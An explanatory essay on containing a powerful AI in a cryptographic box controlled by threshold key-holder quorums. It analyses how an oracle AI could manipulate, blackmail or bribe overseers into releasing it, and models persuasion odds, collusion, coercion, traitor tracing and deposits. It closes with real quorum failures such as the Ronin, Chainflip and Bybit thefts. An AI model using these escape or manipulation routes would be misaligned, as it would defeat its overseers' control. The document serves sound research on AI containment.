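In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom warned that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might use manipulation, false benevolence, blackmail or bribery to trick or convince its human overseers into giving it more control. It might also give answers whose effects on the world eventually led to its release. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that people might become dependent on an oracle, though it still describes one as strictly safer than an AI free to act.

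Dependence on the AI is an especially awkward common cause because it can sway the holders without any deception. If a box has produced ten useful medicines, refusing the eleventh request will seem unreasonable to every holder at once. That record may be a good reason to trust the AI, but holders can't tell from the record alone whether it is.

### Approving without reading

The most direct remedy is to have different people approve a release and read it. The operators appoint a reader who has no share of the key. The key-share holders see the result of the check, the evidence that the ciphertext came from the agreed run, and the reader's name. If they approve, each encrypts their part of the decryption so that only the reader can open it. The reader combines the parts and is the only person who sees the text.

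The holders then vote without having read the answer, which matters more for some answers than for others. It matters little for a proof, because a proof checker has already tested it more thoroughly than any holder could. But if the answer is a plan for reforming an economy, the people who can veto its release can judge only whether everyone followed the procedure.

A reader who falls under the AI's influence may try to persuade the holders. Suppose the text sways 90% of its readers. If all five holders in a 3-of-5 quorum read it, the quorum fails 99% of the time. If only a reader without a share sees it, and each holder then has a 30% chance of yielding to a swayed reader, at least three holders yield with probability 0.16, so the quorum fails about 15% of the time (0.9 × 0.16). The 30% is a guess, but it is in the range that human persuaders achieved with opponents in the 2026 experiment.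 The swayed reader might also pass on some of the AI's persuasive skill. Christiano's objection to having people rewrite a dangerous textbook applies here too, because a text that could control a reader could also tell the reader what to say.

The operators can restrict what the reader tells the holders. If the reader may send only one of four prepared reports, that choice conveys at most two bits. The operators can also appoint a new reader for each answer, which prevents one person from accumulating the AI's influence over many runs but loses the previous reader's experience.

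This arrangement protects the key but not the reader. A reader who is persuaded by the text can publish it, follow its advice or build what it describes, all without the key. The operators would have to decide what the reader may do with an answer as carefully as they decide who may decrypt it.

The operators can also make the holders' later opinions less dangerous by using a new key for each run. Once the reader has the approved answer, the operators delete the ciphertexts and enough holders erase their shares. If the group later decides that the AI deserves its freedom, it has no copy to free, though it could still approve a looser design for the next run.

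### Asking again

A quorum that usually refuses can still give way if people keep asking. If a 3-of-5 quorum has a 0.856% chance of failing each time, its chance of failing at least once in R independent requests is

1 − (1 − 0.00856)ᴿ

which is 8% for ten requests and 58% for a hundred. Six requests bring it to about 5%. With the common cause in the earlier example, which raises the chance to 3.3% a time, two requests are enough to pass 6%, and a hundred bring the total above 96%.

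This assumes the persuader has to win over three holders with the same request. A careless procedure can make the task much easier, because in a system like threshold ElGamal a partial decryption remains usable after the request that produced it. Suppose people ask to decrypt the same ciphertext ten times, and each holder has an independent 10% chance of yielding each time. Each holder then has a 65% chance of yielding at least once. If the persuader keeps every partial decryption, the chance of collecting the three needed is 77%, compared with 8% if approvals expire after each request.

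The holders can make approvals expire by refreshing their shares after every refusal, since a part made with an old share doesn't combine with parts made with new ones. They can also limit the number of requests for each ciphertext and delete it when the limit is reached. The limit would also stop people who have a serious reason to ask again, and deleting the ciphertext after one mistaken refusal could destroy a valuable answer.

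Waiting may also help. In the 2025 experiment, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 comparison, the AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The holders could therefore vote twice, a month apart, and release an answer only if k of them agree both times. SoundLogic's change of mind also suggests a second vote is worthwhile.

The persuader could use the month to keep talking, so the holders would need to avoid further contact about the request. A skilled persuader would also claim that the matter couldn't wait. Allowing an exception for emergencies encourages people to invent them, but without an exception the delay will occasionally cause harm in a real emergency. The rule without exceptions is still safer for a boxed AI, because a wrongful release could be irreversible.

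### Choosing the holders

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing holders from different countries and professions would keep them from all falling for the same argument. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested one AI model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using questions about policy, finance and health. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India differed significantly from people in Britain or the United States in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. More than half of the comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference.

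Those comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who only read information cards, so they don't show how the AI's influence alone varied. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, AI had a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. Variety among the holders is still useful against a false report that circulates in one country, or a boss whom several holders share, but it is less reliable against a text that persuades most kinds of people.

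Choosing holders who are individually harder to persuade helps more when they fail independently. In that case, halving each holder's chance of being persuaded, p, from 10% to 5% cuts the failure rate of a 3-of-5 quorum from 0.86% to 0.12%, about a sevenfold improvement. The risk of failure from a common cause only halves, assuming it falls in proportion to p.

Readers of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* discussed choosing key holders to whom the AI would have nothing to offer. One suggested sociopaths, who would not care if an AI threatened to harm the minds it had created. Another replied that sociopaths would still want something, perhaps money or beautiful music. A third proposed choosing a guardian whose every wish the employer could satisfy better than the AI could. The employer would need to know what the guardian wants and what the AI could provide, and it is hard to set limits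 on what a superintelligence could provide. A sociopath would also be a poor choice because other people may offer the guardian bribes.

### If the AI could persuade anyone

Many people who worry about advanced AI would reject the low values of p. Christiano argues in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI systems better than the best humans at almost everything could arrive soon, and that their advantages over people would include politics and persuasion. Yudkowsky argues that when you can't imagine what would change your mind, you have learned only that your own search failed, and a much more capable mind might find the argument you missed.

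If such an AI could sway 99% of the people who read its answer, a 5-of-5 quorum of readers would fail 95% of the time. Lowering that failure rate below 10% would take 230 holders, each with a veto. Even if each of them approved 99% of good answers, the group would release only about one good answer in ten.

Present evidence doesn't show persuasiveness rising that steeply. In the 2025 experiment, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Two versions of one model, equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because the company had given them different further training, so size was not the main factor. In the 2026 experiment, AI could say more than coached debaters in the same time, but it lost its advantage over them when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed.

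None of this sets an upper limit on how persuasive later systems could be. The models in these experiments were far weaker than the AI for which someone would build a cryptographic box, and a trend among them can't show what a superintelligence could do with a page of text. Two people held out against Yudkowsky, but he was a human playing the part of a superintelligence.

The objection is strongest against a quorum whose members read the answers. It is much weaker against holders who decide before anyone has read the answers, because the AI can't persuade people it has no way to reach. Their p depends on the people and the other AI systems around them. If operators expect a boxed AI to persuade almost anyone, they should put more effort into keeping its words from the holders than into adding holders.

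## Coercion, bribery and collusion among key holders

Key holders can receive threats, court orders and offers of money from other people even if they have never read any of the AI's output. How well a quorum resists this pressure depends on how many holders someone can reach and what happens to those who yield.

### Hedderich's kill switch

In *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, Karl Hedderich proposed a quorum that could switch an AI off as well as keep it contained. Developers would train and run the AI under a symmetric form of FHE, in which both encryption and decryption require the secret key.

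1. The developers split the key so that k of n holders must act together to send the AI a question or read its answer.
2. The shares come together only inside an obfuscated program, so nobody sees the whole key.
3. The holders are a varied group whose identities are secret. They watch what goes in and what comes out.
4. If the AI behaves badly, enough of them destroy their shares that the rest can't form a quorum. The AI can then no longer make sense of the world, because nobody can encrypt anything for it to read.

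In another version, Hedderich imagined giving everyone on Earth a share, where deleting any one share would disable the AI. Nobody would have to define good behaviour, because the AI would keep working only while everyone was content with it. But about two people die every second, so the AI would stop almost at once unless others inherited their shares. Anyone could also demand a ransom for not deleting their share.

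One reader objected that people can only notice bad behaviour if they see the decrypted text, which makes them the weakest link. Hedderich agreed, and said he meant the scheme as a marginal improvement over a physical switch, with the added benefit of making the AI harder to steal. Another reader thought a physical switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly as much, and that the switch had never been the weak part. The AI might threaten enough key holders, tempt a rival company into stealing its code, or seem so helpful that people let it run the world.

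Hedderich replied that stolen code is useless without the key, that nobody can threaten key holders without knowing who they are, and that people could use both a physical switch and a cryptographic one. He is right about theft. Destroying the key shares disables every encrypted copy wherever it is, while a physical switch stops only the machines in one room. Neither switch helps with an AI that everyone trusts, because nobody would use either one.

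He also assumed that the AI would have to break its encryption or covertly manipulate people before it could threaten the holders. But other people can threaten them without the AI's help, and some may want it destroyed rather than released. In a 5-of-7 quorum, a rival can end the project by forcing three holders to delete their shares, which is easier than forcing five to decrypt.

### Holders in different countries

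A kidnapper who wants an answer from a 5-of-7 quorum has to force five people to cooperate before the others find out and refresh or destroy their shares. If each victim has an independent 30% chance of getting a warning out, the chance that no warning gets out is only 17%.

A kidnapped holder can't easily give a false share, because the kidnapper can test it against its public counterpart. In the toy ElGamal example, the first holder's share is 10 and its public counterpart is 8¹⁰, which is 93. If the holder claims the share is 12, the kidnapper can compute 8¹² and get 81 instead of 93.

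Courts work more openly, though they may order a holder to keep a demand secret. They can fine or jail a holder who refuses to cooperate, but their power over people in other countries is limited. Operators can therefore spread holders across countries so that no state can reach enough of them to force a decryption or block one. For a 5-of-7 quorum, that means no more than two holders per state, and so at least four countries. Two states with two holders each could still block every release together, although they couldn't decrypt anything. With each holder in a different country, no two states could block a release.

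A state may be able to put pressure on key holders who live outside its borders. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American cloud companies control, even if the servers are abroad. A US court can therefore obtain an unencrypted share stored in such a company's cloud, wherever its holder lives. A holder may also have relatives in another country, travel there, or work for a company based there. The operators have to count every holder a state could put pressure on, including those who have never been its citizens.

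A state that can coerce k holders can force a decryption even if the others are abroad. States can also ask their allies for help, so holders spread across seven allied countries may be less independent than holders in four countries that distrust one another. Spreading holders across countries would also hinder a court that had a good reason to see an output, such as evidence that the AI had helped someone commit a crime.

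A state that can't reach any of the key holders may still control the company that built the AI, and could order it to train another one without the box. Spreading out the key holders protects the existing ciphertexts, but not the knowledge of how to build another AI.

### Keeping the holders' names secret

Anonymity protects key holders because an attacker can't threaten them without knowing who they are. But whoever appointed them has a list of their names, which makes that person an obvious target. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from confirming that seven holders are really seven people, that they live in different countries, or that none of them works for the developer.

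Keeping key holders' names secret is less useful against bribery, because the holders can come to a buyer who doesn't know who they are. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises on the internet for shares of a secret. The advertisement describes an elaborate cryptographic method for collecting the shares and promises every seller a large payment and "immunity".

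Anonymous holders may even be easier to bribe, since they have no public reputation to lose. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) consider it unrealistic to assume that any fraction of an anonymous group with no prior reputation is perfectly honest. A quorum's secrecy depends on such an assumption, because at least n−k+1 holders must refuse to misuse their shares.

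Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* describes a compromise between secrecy and accountability, in which group signatures hide the signers from the public but someone with a secret tracing key can identify them. If the holders signed each approval this way, an inspector could find out who had approved a harmful release without the operators publishing anyone's name. The inspector's key would need protection too, perhaps by splitting it among people in other countries. However, the signatures would not identify holders who decrypted something in private, because holders sign only official approvals.

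### Why collusion can leave no trace

If k holders get a copy of a ciphertext from someone who runs the machines, they can compute and combine their partial decryptions on their own computers. The original ciphertext doesn't change, the other holders receive no message, and the official log gains no entry. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that whoever divided the secret among the holders can't detect this, let alone prove it to a judge.

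Even a stolen share doesn't show who sold it. In the 2-of-3 example, the first and third holders can combine their shares, 10 and 16, to work out the line 7 + 3x and the second holder's share, 13. They could sell the 13, so that the innocent second holder is blamed, or sell the key itself, 7, which doesn't identify any holder. Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe both tricks in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* and conclude that holders can currently profit from a bribe without risk.

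### Tracing a decoder to its makers

Boneh, Partap and Rotem make collusion riskier by designing encryption whose misuse an investigator can trace. They assume that the colluders sell a decoder, a program built from their shares that turns ciphertexts into readable text. The colluders may have scrambled its code, so the investigator only feeds it ciphertexts and looks at the results. A simplified version of one tracing method shows why this can be enough to trace the misuse.

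1. The investigator prepares a series of test ciphertexts. In test 0 every share works, in test 1 the first holder's share doesn't, in test 2 neither the first nor the second does, and so on until no share works.
2. Nobody can tell test 1 from test 2 without the second holder's share. The same is true of every other pair of neighbouring tests.
3. The decoder succeeds on test 0 and fails on the last test, so its behaviour must change somewhere in between.
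4. If it changes between test 1 and test 2, its makers must have used the second holder's share.

Suppose the second, fourth and fifth holders of a 3-of-5 quorum build a decoder. It works on tests 0 and 1 but fails on test 2, where only two of its three shares still work, and this failure exposes the second holder. The decoder also fails on every later test, so the investigator learns nothing about the other two colluders.

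Many published schemes have this limitation. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026), in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, proved that with existing techniques, identifying nearly all the culprits requires ciphertexts that grow at least in proportion to k. That may be a serious problem for a blockchain with thousands of key holders, but it is probably manageable for a box with a k of five.

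A group smaller than k can also sell a decoder, which the buyer completes with partial decryptions from other holders. Boneh and colleagues showed in 2024 that tracing can be impossible if such a decoder accepts only the exact number of parts it lacks, because the investigator can't find a combination that works. This difficulty arises only when there are many holders. If three holders in a 5-of-7 scheme sold such a decoder, it would need two more parts, so an investigator with the holders' cooperation would have only 21 pairs to try, six of which would work.

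Canard, Papon and Phan (2025) observe in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* that the original schemes leave tracing to a single authority with a secret key, and they propose making tracing public. For a boxed AI, this would leave colluders one fewer official to bribe.

Somebody still has to hand over the decoder, and the colluders may never make one. They could instead run an anonymous decryption service and shut it down as soon as a suspicious ciphertext arrived. The 2024 paper argues that buyers might avoid such a service because the sellers would read each answer first and could exploit it themselves. This is convincing for a trading tip, which loses its value once someone else has acted on it. But a working AI or a cure for a disease is still valuable to a buyer even if the seller has a copy.

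A buyer who wants the AI itself needs the holders' shares only once. The holders can decrypt the AI's code and sell it, and nothing in the decrypted code shows whose shares were used. Tracing might therefore deter holders from selling a lasting ability to decrypt, but it does little to protect the code, which is the most valuable thing in the box.

The tracing schemes are also designed for ordinary threshold encryption rather than FHE. *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives one scheme with small keys and ciphertexts and a second, lattice-based candidate that may resist quantum computers. The lattice version leaves a gap between the number of holders who learn nothing and the number who can decrypt. A box with an obfuscated release program could use a traceable scheme when the program encrypts an approved answer to the holders' shared key, because nobody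 needs to compute on the encrypted answer.

### Making colluders produce evidence

Dziembowski and colleagues try to ensure that colluders always create evidence against one another. It is not enough for the dealer to sign each share. A signed share in the wrong hands would prove misconduct, but colluders can remove the signatures before exchanging shares. They can also use a multiparty computation to learn the secret, or only the part they want, without seeing one another's shares.

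Their scheme prevents this by making reconstruction depend on an enormous number of hash computations. A single computer can do these quickly, but a multiparty computation would be impractically slow. At least one colluder therefore has to compute the hashes alone, and obtains data that can serve as proof of the collusion.

1. Each holder pays a deposit to a judge, which can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out by fixed rules.
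2. The dealer distributes the shares and sets the earliest time at which the holders may rebuild the secret.
3. If k holders rebuild it sooner, at least one of them obtains a proof.
4. That person can send the proof to the judge, which confiscates a guilty holder's deposit.

Nobody can forge a proof against an honest holder, even if the dealer and all the other holders conspire. But an honest holder can get a proof against anyone else only by joining the illegal reconstruction, so by the time a loyal informer has the evidence, the secret has already been exposed. That may be tolerable in a sealed-bid auction, one of the scheme's intended uses, but it is harder to accept when the secret is the key to a dangerous AI.

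The scheme also conflicts with threshold decryption, because the hash computations stop the holders from using their shares together unless one of them sees the key. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that a committee with such shares can't sign anything without first revealing the signing key to one of its members. The holders of an FHE key would face the same problem the first time they decrypted an answer. The method might suit a key that opens only one approved answer, since revealing it at the end would do no further harm.

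Colluders who trust one another completely have no reason to use their proofs. According to IACR (2025), the scheme's guarantee holds only if no large group has this level of trust. Five officials of one government might well be such a group.

### Paying the informer

Kelkar and colleagues worked out how large the deposits and rewards must be for a colluder to betray the others. Suppose that in a 5-of-7 scheme, five holders could each make $1 million by selling an answer, and all seven have deposited slightly more than $1.2 million. If exactly one person submits proof of the collusion, that person receives about $6 million and all seven holders lose their deposits, including the two honest ones. The informer's net gain is about $4.8 million. If two or more people inform, all the deposits are still lost, but nobody gets a reward.

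Each member would gain so much from betraying the others that joining the conspiracy looks foolish. But the colluders can respond with their own contract, in which each pays a second deposit and loses it if anyone informs. The paper calls this smart collusion and compares it to the threats the Mafia uses to enforce silence.

In this example, each of the four betrayed colluders makes $1 million from the sale and loses the $1.2 million official deposit, a net loss of $200,000. A private contract that takes $800,000 from the informer and divides it among them would cover their losses. The official deposit therefore protects only against private deposits of up to about $800,000. With a thousand colluders and the same net loss per person, each would need a private deposit of almost $200 million, so the method is much stronger for a large blockchain committee than for a box with a few key holders.

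No official deposit can stop colluders who can make their private deposits as large as they like. Kelkar and colleagues proved that this holds even if the informer is anonymous and the evidence identifies every conspirator. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) finds a similar weakness in blockchains, where validators may plan together to sign contradictory records. Rewards for reporting them don't break up the group if its members have put up enough collateral.

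In that analysis, a deposit that its owner has already withdrawn can't pay for a later reward. A box's operators would have to be just as careful when key holders retire, because a former holder who has taken back the deposit but secretly kept an old share can sell it without risking any money. The operators should keep each deposit until the shares from that holder's time can no longer be used to decrypt anything.

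All these calculations depend on what motivates the colluders. Gong (2025), in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion*, points out that Kelkar and colleagues consider only people who respond to incentives. Two earlier designs also allow for some malicious members, and for groups whose members never harm one another. Against such loyal groups, payments can at most limit the group's size, and only when a secret becomes less valuable to each person as more people learn it. These designs give the operators no assurance about a holder who believes the AI deserves its freedom, or one whose child is a hostage.

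### Deposits against the value of a superintelligence

A deposit deters a sale only if it is larger than the seller's gain. This is easy to arrange for a shared cryptocurrency wallet, whose contents have a known value. Kelkar and colleagues say that the gain from misusing threshold decryption in general has no such limit, and that good protection may be impossible if the value can suddenly jump. If a buyer would pay five key holders $1 trillion for a superintelligence, split equally, each would need more than $200 billion at stake. Operators who required such deposits would have to choose key holders almost entirely by wealth.

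Changing keys often can reduce the deposits needed to deter collusion. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies quorums that keep blockchain transactions secret until their order is final. A buyer who can decrypt them early may profit from every new block, while the key holders who sold the access lose their deposits only once. If early access is worth $10,000 a day and the key lasts a year, the deposits have to cover $3.65 million. With a new key each day, they have to cover only $10,000.

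Using a new key for each run would help a box much less, because each key decrypts the AI as well as that run's answer. A thief who obtains the AI can keep using it after the operators change the key.

Penalties also work only if someone can still impose them. Colluders who expected a superintelligence to help them might expect to avoid both prison and the loss of their deposits. A forfeited deposit can repay the owner of an emptied wallet, but it can't reverse the release of a dangerous AI.

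Deposits are more useful against small-time corruption, such as the sale of one commercially valuable answer to a company that poses no wider danger. For the larger threat, the operators could pay holders to report a bribe or threat before anyone decrypts anything. They could also send fake offers, so that a tempted holder wouldn't know whether a buyer was real. Holders might invent bribes or threats to collect the reward, so rewards should be modest and require some evidence.

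### When the quorum itself is the danger

The discussion so far has treated the quorum as something to protect. *FHE Can't Save Us*, first posted in August 2024 and rewritten in 2026, argues that a successful box would itself be dangerous. Better containment leaves fewer people with access to the AI, and whoever controls the keys and the safety test decides whether the world gets a superintelligence. That much power in one place is a risk no matter who holds it.

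The post's answer is to divide the keys and the computation among nations or institutions. It argues that if such an AI is coming anyway, development by a broad coalition would be preferable to development by a single laboratory or government. But it describes companies as unlikely to accept even an ordinary box, since they build AI to deploy it. An earlier draft by the same author describes a decentralised box as even less likely, because gaining power is a large part of the reason for building advanced AI.

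The draft also concedes that dividing the key only partly solves the problem. The parties have to agree on the arrangement, so control passes from one organisation to a coalition. A 5-of-7 quorum of governments protects its members from one another, but if five of them decide to use the AI against everyone else, the cryptography cannot stop them. The holders perform the same computation whether they are colluding or properly approving a release. Only a treaty, charter or law can make approval legitimate and collusion a crime, and the same five governments may be responsible for enforcing it.

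The draft suggests sending all the AI's output through a public channel so that no group could use the AI in secret. Everyone would see what the coalition was asking for and getting, but they would also read whatever the AI wrote, including instructions for weapons or text meant to manipulate its readers. Keeping the channel private removes that danger but makes secret use possible again.

The operators could publish a record of each decryption without revealing the answer. The record might give the date, the length of the answer, the general subject of the question and the institutions that approved the decryption. Citizens of the countries involved would at least notice if, for example, the box had answered 40 questions about missiles and none about medicine.

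A public record can also help informers. Kelkar and colleagues describe services that log every official request. A customer served outside the log can prove that the holders bypassed it. The holders' deposits stay locked for as long as the service runs, so to keep a customer quiet, they would have to lock up the customer's money indefinitely too. Most customers would refuse, though a buyer of a superintelligence might accept. Neither a log nor a public channel stops k holders from decrypting a copied ciphertext in private.

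### Powers that don't require a share

Several people can have great influence over a box without holding any part of its key.

| Power | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the holders | Give k places to allies |
| Choosing the questions | Set the AI to work on a weapon |
| Writing the release check | Hide an exception in it, or make every answer fail |
| Running the machines | Copy ciphertexts, supply forged ones or stop the run |
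| Receiving the output | Use, alter or suppress an approved answer |

Whoever appoints the key holders can gain control of the key. If one government fills every vacancy in a 5-of-7 quorum and one of the original holders retires each year, after five years it will have appointed enough holders to decrypt anything. Giving different institutions the right to fill different places prevents this. The existing holders could also refuse to create a share for a newcomer they distrusted, but this power may let them choose their own successors.

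Hedderich's design divides control over what the AI is asked, because nobody can encrypt a question for it without a quorum. Under public-key FHE, anyone with the public key can encrypt a question, so whoever runs the machines can decide what the AI works on. To divide control there too, the operators would need a separate rule that the machines accept only questions approved by several institutions, and the key holders would need to check that the run had used an approved question.

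If only one company gets a new medicine from the boxed AI, it can charge what it likes or deny that the medicine exists. Dividing the right to receive answers among three rival institutions makes an answer much harder to suppress, but exposes three sets of readers to text that may be dangerous.

A developer who has kept an unencrypted copy of the AI has the greatest power of all, and needs nobody's consent to use it.

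## How quorums have failed and held in practice

Nobody has yet kept an AI in a cryptographic box, so the nearest evidence comes from people who share control of something else. Cryptocurrency companies divide the authority to move money, an association of cryptographers divided the key to its own election, and the operators of the internet's address system divide access to its most important signing key. Most of these groups sign things instead of decrypting them, but the key holders and their computers can fail in the same ways.

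### Nine seats and one company

Ronin is a blockchain that the game company Sky Mavis built for players of Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held their pooled deposits. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve Ronin's transactions. On March 23, 2022, thieves produced five valid signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $622 million.

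Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran another. In late 2021, during a surge of new users, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement lasted about a month, but nobody cancelled the permission, so a break-in at Sky Mavis alone gave the thieves all five signatures.

Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of breaking into any one organisation, independently of the others. Their chance of getting five of the nine signatures depends on how many validators the largest organisation controls. The table assumes that a different organisation runs each of the other validators.

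| Validators the largest organisation controls | Chance that thieves get five signatures |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.003% |

Someone could get enough keys to control Ronin by breaking into one organisation. Cancelling the old permission would have cut the risk from 5% to 1.1%, still about 340 times the risk with nine separate organisations. A box's operators should therefore work out the fewest organisations, buildings or suppliers someone would have to break into to get k shares.

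Nobody noticed the theft for six days, although the transfers were visible on a public ledger. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, Sky Mavis found out when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) reported that the company then planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100.

### A hundred shares behind one flaw

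Chainflip, an exchange that swaps currencies between blockchains, had 150 validators in 2026. Each held one share of the signing key, any 100 of them could sign, and they replaced the key every three days. On November 21, somebody used valid signatures that the network had never requested to take about $12.6 million, nearly everything in the exchange's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how this probably happened, though the investigation continues. The attacker registered as a candidate validator and never joined the active group, but registering was enough to make the existing validators accept the attacker's network connections. A flaw in the validators' networking library, which came from an outside supplier, then let the attacker run code on their machines and copy their shares. The first theft came less than 20 hours after the registration.

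If the attacker had needed a separate attack for each validator, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of getting at least 100 shares would have been about one in 37,000. But the validators shared software with a flaw that made the size of the quorum almost irrelevant. THORChain, another network that uses threshold signing, lost about $10 million in May 2026 to an attack on the signing process itself.

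Replacing the key every three days didn't help either. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reports that the last replacement came about two and a half days before the theft. Frequent replacement hinders a thief who collects shares slowly, but this thief took them all within a day.

An automated monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft. The monitor was still on trial and had raised false alarms before, so Chainflip had not connected it to the system that alerts staff. A team member raised the alarm 52 minutes later, and by then the attacker had emptied the Ethereum vault. The validators had a new key by 8:22 that morning. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* points out that three hours later the attacker used the old key to take the last 10.48 bitcoin.

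A box's operators could make the same mistake by changing the key after a theft but keeping the ciphertexts that the old key can decrypt.

### Several signers and one screen

Thieves took 401,347 ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without having to steal a signer's key. Communications of the ACM valued the theft at $1.46 billion. Bybit kept much of its customers' ether in a cold wallet, which it used only for occasional large transfers, and at least three signers had to approve each one. On February 21, 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets, but their approval gave the thieves control of the cold wallet.

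The signers used a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how attackers tricked one of the supplier's developers earlier that month, took over his computer and stole temporary passes to the supplier's cloud account. They avoided notice by working during his normal hours. They then changed the web page so that it showed Bybit's signers an ordinary transfer but gave them a different instruction to sign.

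That instruction replaced the program that enforced the wallet's rules with one the attackers had written, which let them empty the wallet without any signer's approval. The signers' hardware devices had received the real instruction but displayed it as hard-to-interpret code. The attackers had designed their malicious code specifically for Bybit's signers, according to the security firm Sygnia's findings in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

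In the common-cause model, this is a quorum with β close to 1. A fourth or fifth signer would have seen the same routine transfer on the same page. Background checks and higher salaries wouldn't have helped, because no signer meant to do anything wrong.

A screen showing false information could also lead a box's holders to decrypt a forged ciphertext of the kind that reveals the key when decrypted. Each holder therefore needs a way to check the ciphertext without relying on the screen that displays the approval request. They could calculate its fingerprint on separate machines, with software from different suppliers, and compare the results by telephone.

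*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes Safe{Wallet} as widely used. Popularity is usually a good reason to choose security software, since more people have looked for its faults. But it also makes holders who choose separately more likely to pick the same tool, so the operators have to compare the holders' choices.

### The election that nobody could count

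In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its own election, although the encrypted votes were intact. The election used the Helios voting system, with the three members of the election committee as trustees. All three had to use their shares to decrypt the totals, but one of them, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement reproduced in *When your security is too secure*.

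Heise's *WTF* remarks that the association had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. Requiring all three trustees did prevent any two from reading individual ballots. But if each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, such a group has a 14% chance of losing the result, compared with 0.7% for a 2-of-3 group. These trustees were specialists in cryptography, so expertise does not remove the need for a spare share.

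The association started a new election at once. It also changed its quorum to two of three trustees, and Yung resigned and another trustee took over, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). The association promised the trustees a written procedure to follow before and during an election. This may matter as much as the new quorum, because a rehearsal in which every trustee decrypted a test message could have revealed a missing key before anyone voted. A rehearsal wouldn't help with a key lost later, so the spare share is still necessary.

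The association had to ask its members to vote again, which took some time and was embarrassing. But if the only copy of a boxed AI were encrypted under a lost key, its operators would have to train another one. A readable copy kept for emergencies would let whoever held it bypass the quorum, so the backup would need a separate key and its own quorum.

A claim that a share is lost is also hard to disprove. If decryption requires every holder's share, someone who opposed a release could block it by saying that their disk had failed, and the others wouldn't learn the real reason. Regular tests wouldn't prevent this, but a holder who had passed one the day before would have a harder time explaining the loss.

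### The key to the internet's root

When somebody visits a website, their computer looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) and gets a numerical address. A system called DNSSEC adds signatures to the replies so that computers can recognise forged ones. Each signature depends on one higher up, and the chain ends at a root key that computers checking the signatures must already trust. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the DNS, has guarded this key since 2010.

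ICANN initially kept copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site had seven volunteer crypto officers from the wider internet community, and at least three of them had to take part to switch on a device. Seven other volunteers held recovery shares, and any five of them could help restore the key from an encrypted backup. The whole key exists inside each device, so the officers' quorum relies on safes, locks and smart cards instead of threshold cryptography.

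This arrangement sets a higher quorum for restoring the key on new equipment than for using it under supervision. A box's operators could similarly let four of seven holders release an approved answer but require six to restore the key or change the release check. The six-holder quorum would need its own shares or locks, since any four holders could otherwise use their shares for anything.

The officers use the key in ceremonies about four times a year. The process is unusually open, although *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) calls it covert. ICANN publishes the officers' names and a script for each ceremony, broadcasts the proceedings and records every departure from the script. Outsiders can therefore check who the officers are and whether they follow the script, whereas the holders in Hedderich's kill switch are anonymous.

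During a ceremony, the officers' device signs a set of working keys that another organisation, Verisign, has prepared. Verisign's representative reads out the request's fingerprint as a list of words, and the others compare it with the words on the screen. To go unnoticed, a false screen would have to match the words read aloud by someone from a different organisation. Bybit's signers didn't have this kind of check.

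The record includes many problems, mostly delays. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe postponed a ceremony by several days. The pandemic then stopped officers from travelling. Several of them sent ICANN the keys to their safe-deposit boxes, and ICANN's staff opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. The staff also produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so they would need fewer ceremonies.

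For a while, one organisation therefore held what three officers were supposed to bring separately. Ronin made a similar exception when it was busy, but nobody noticed when it outlasted the emergency. ICANN's exception was public, and a timeline from NOG.fi shows face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022. A box's operators will probably need emergency exceptions too, and should give each one an expiry date and announce when it has ended.

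Changing the root key has been slow as well. ICANN planned the first change for 2017 but postponed it for a year because its measurements didn't show clearly whether computers around the world were ready. Preparations for the second began in 2020, but the pandemic interrupted them. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the devices that held it were nearing the end of their supported life. It made the present key in 2024.

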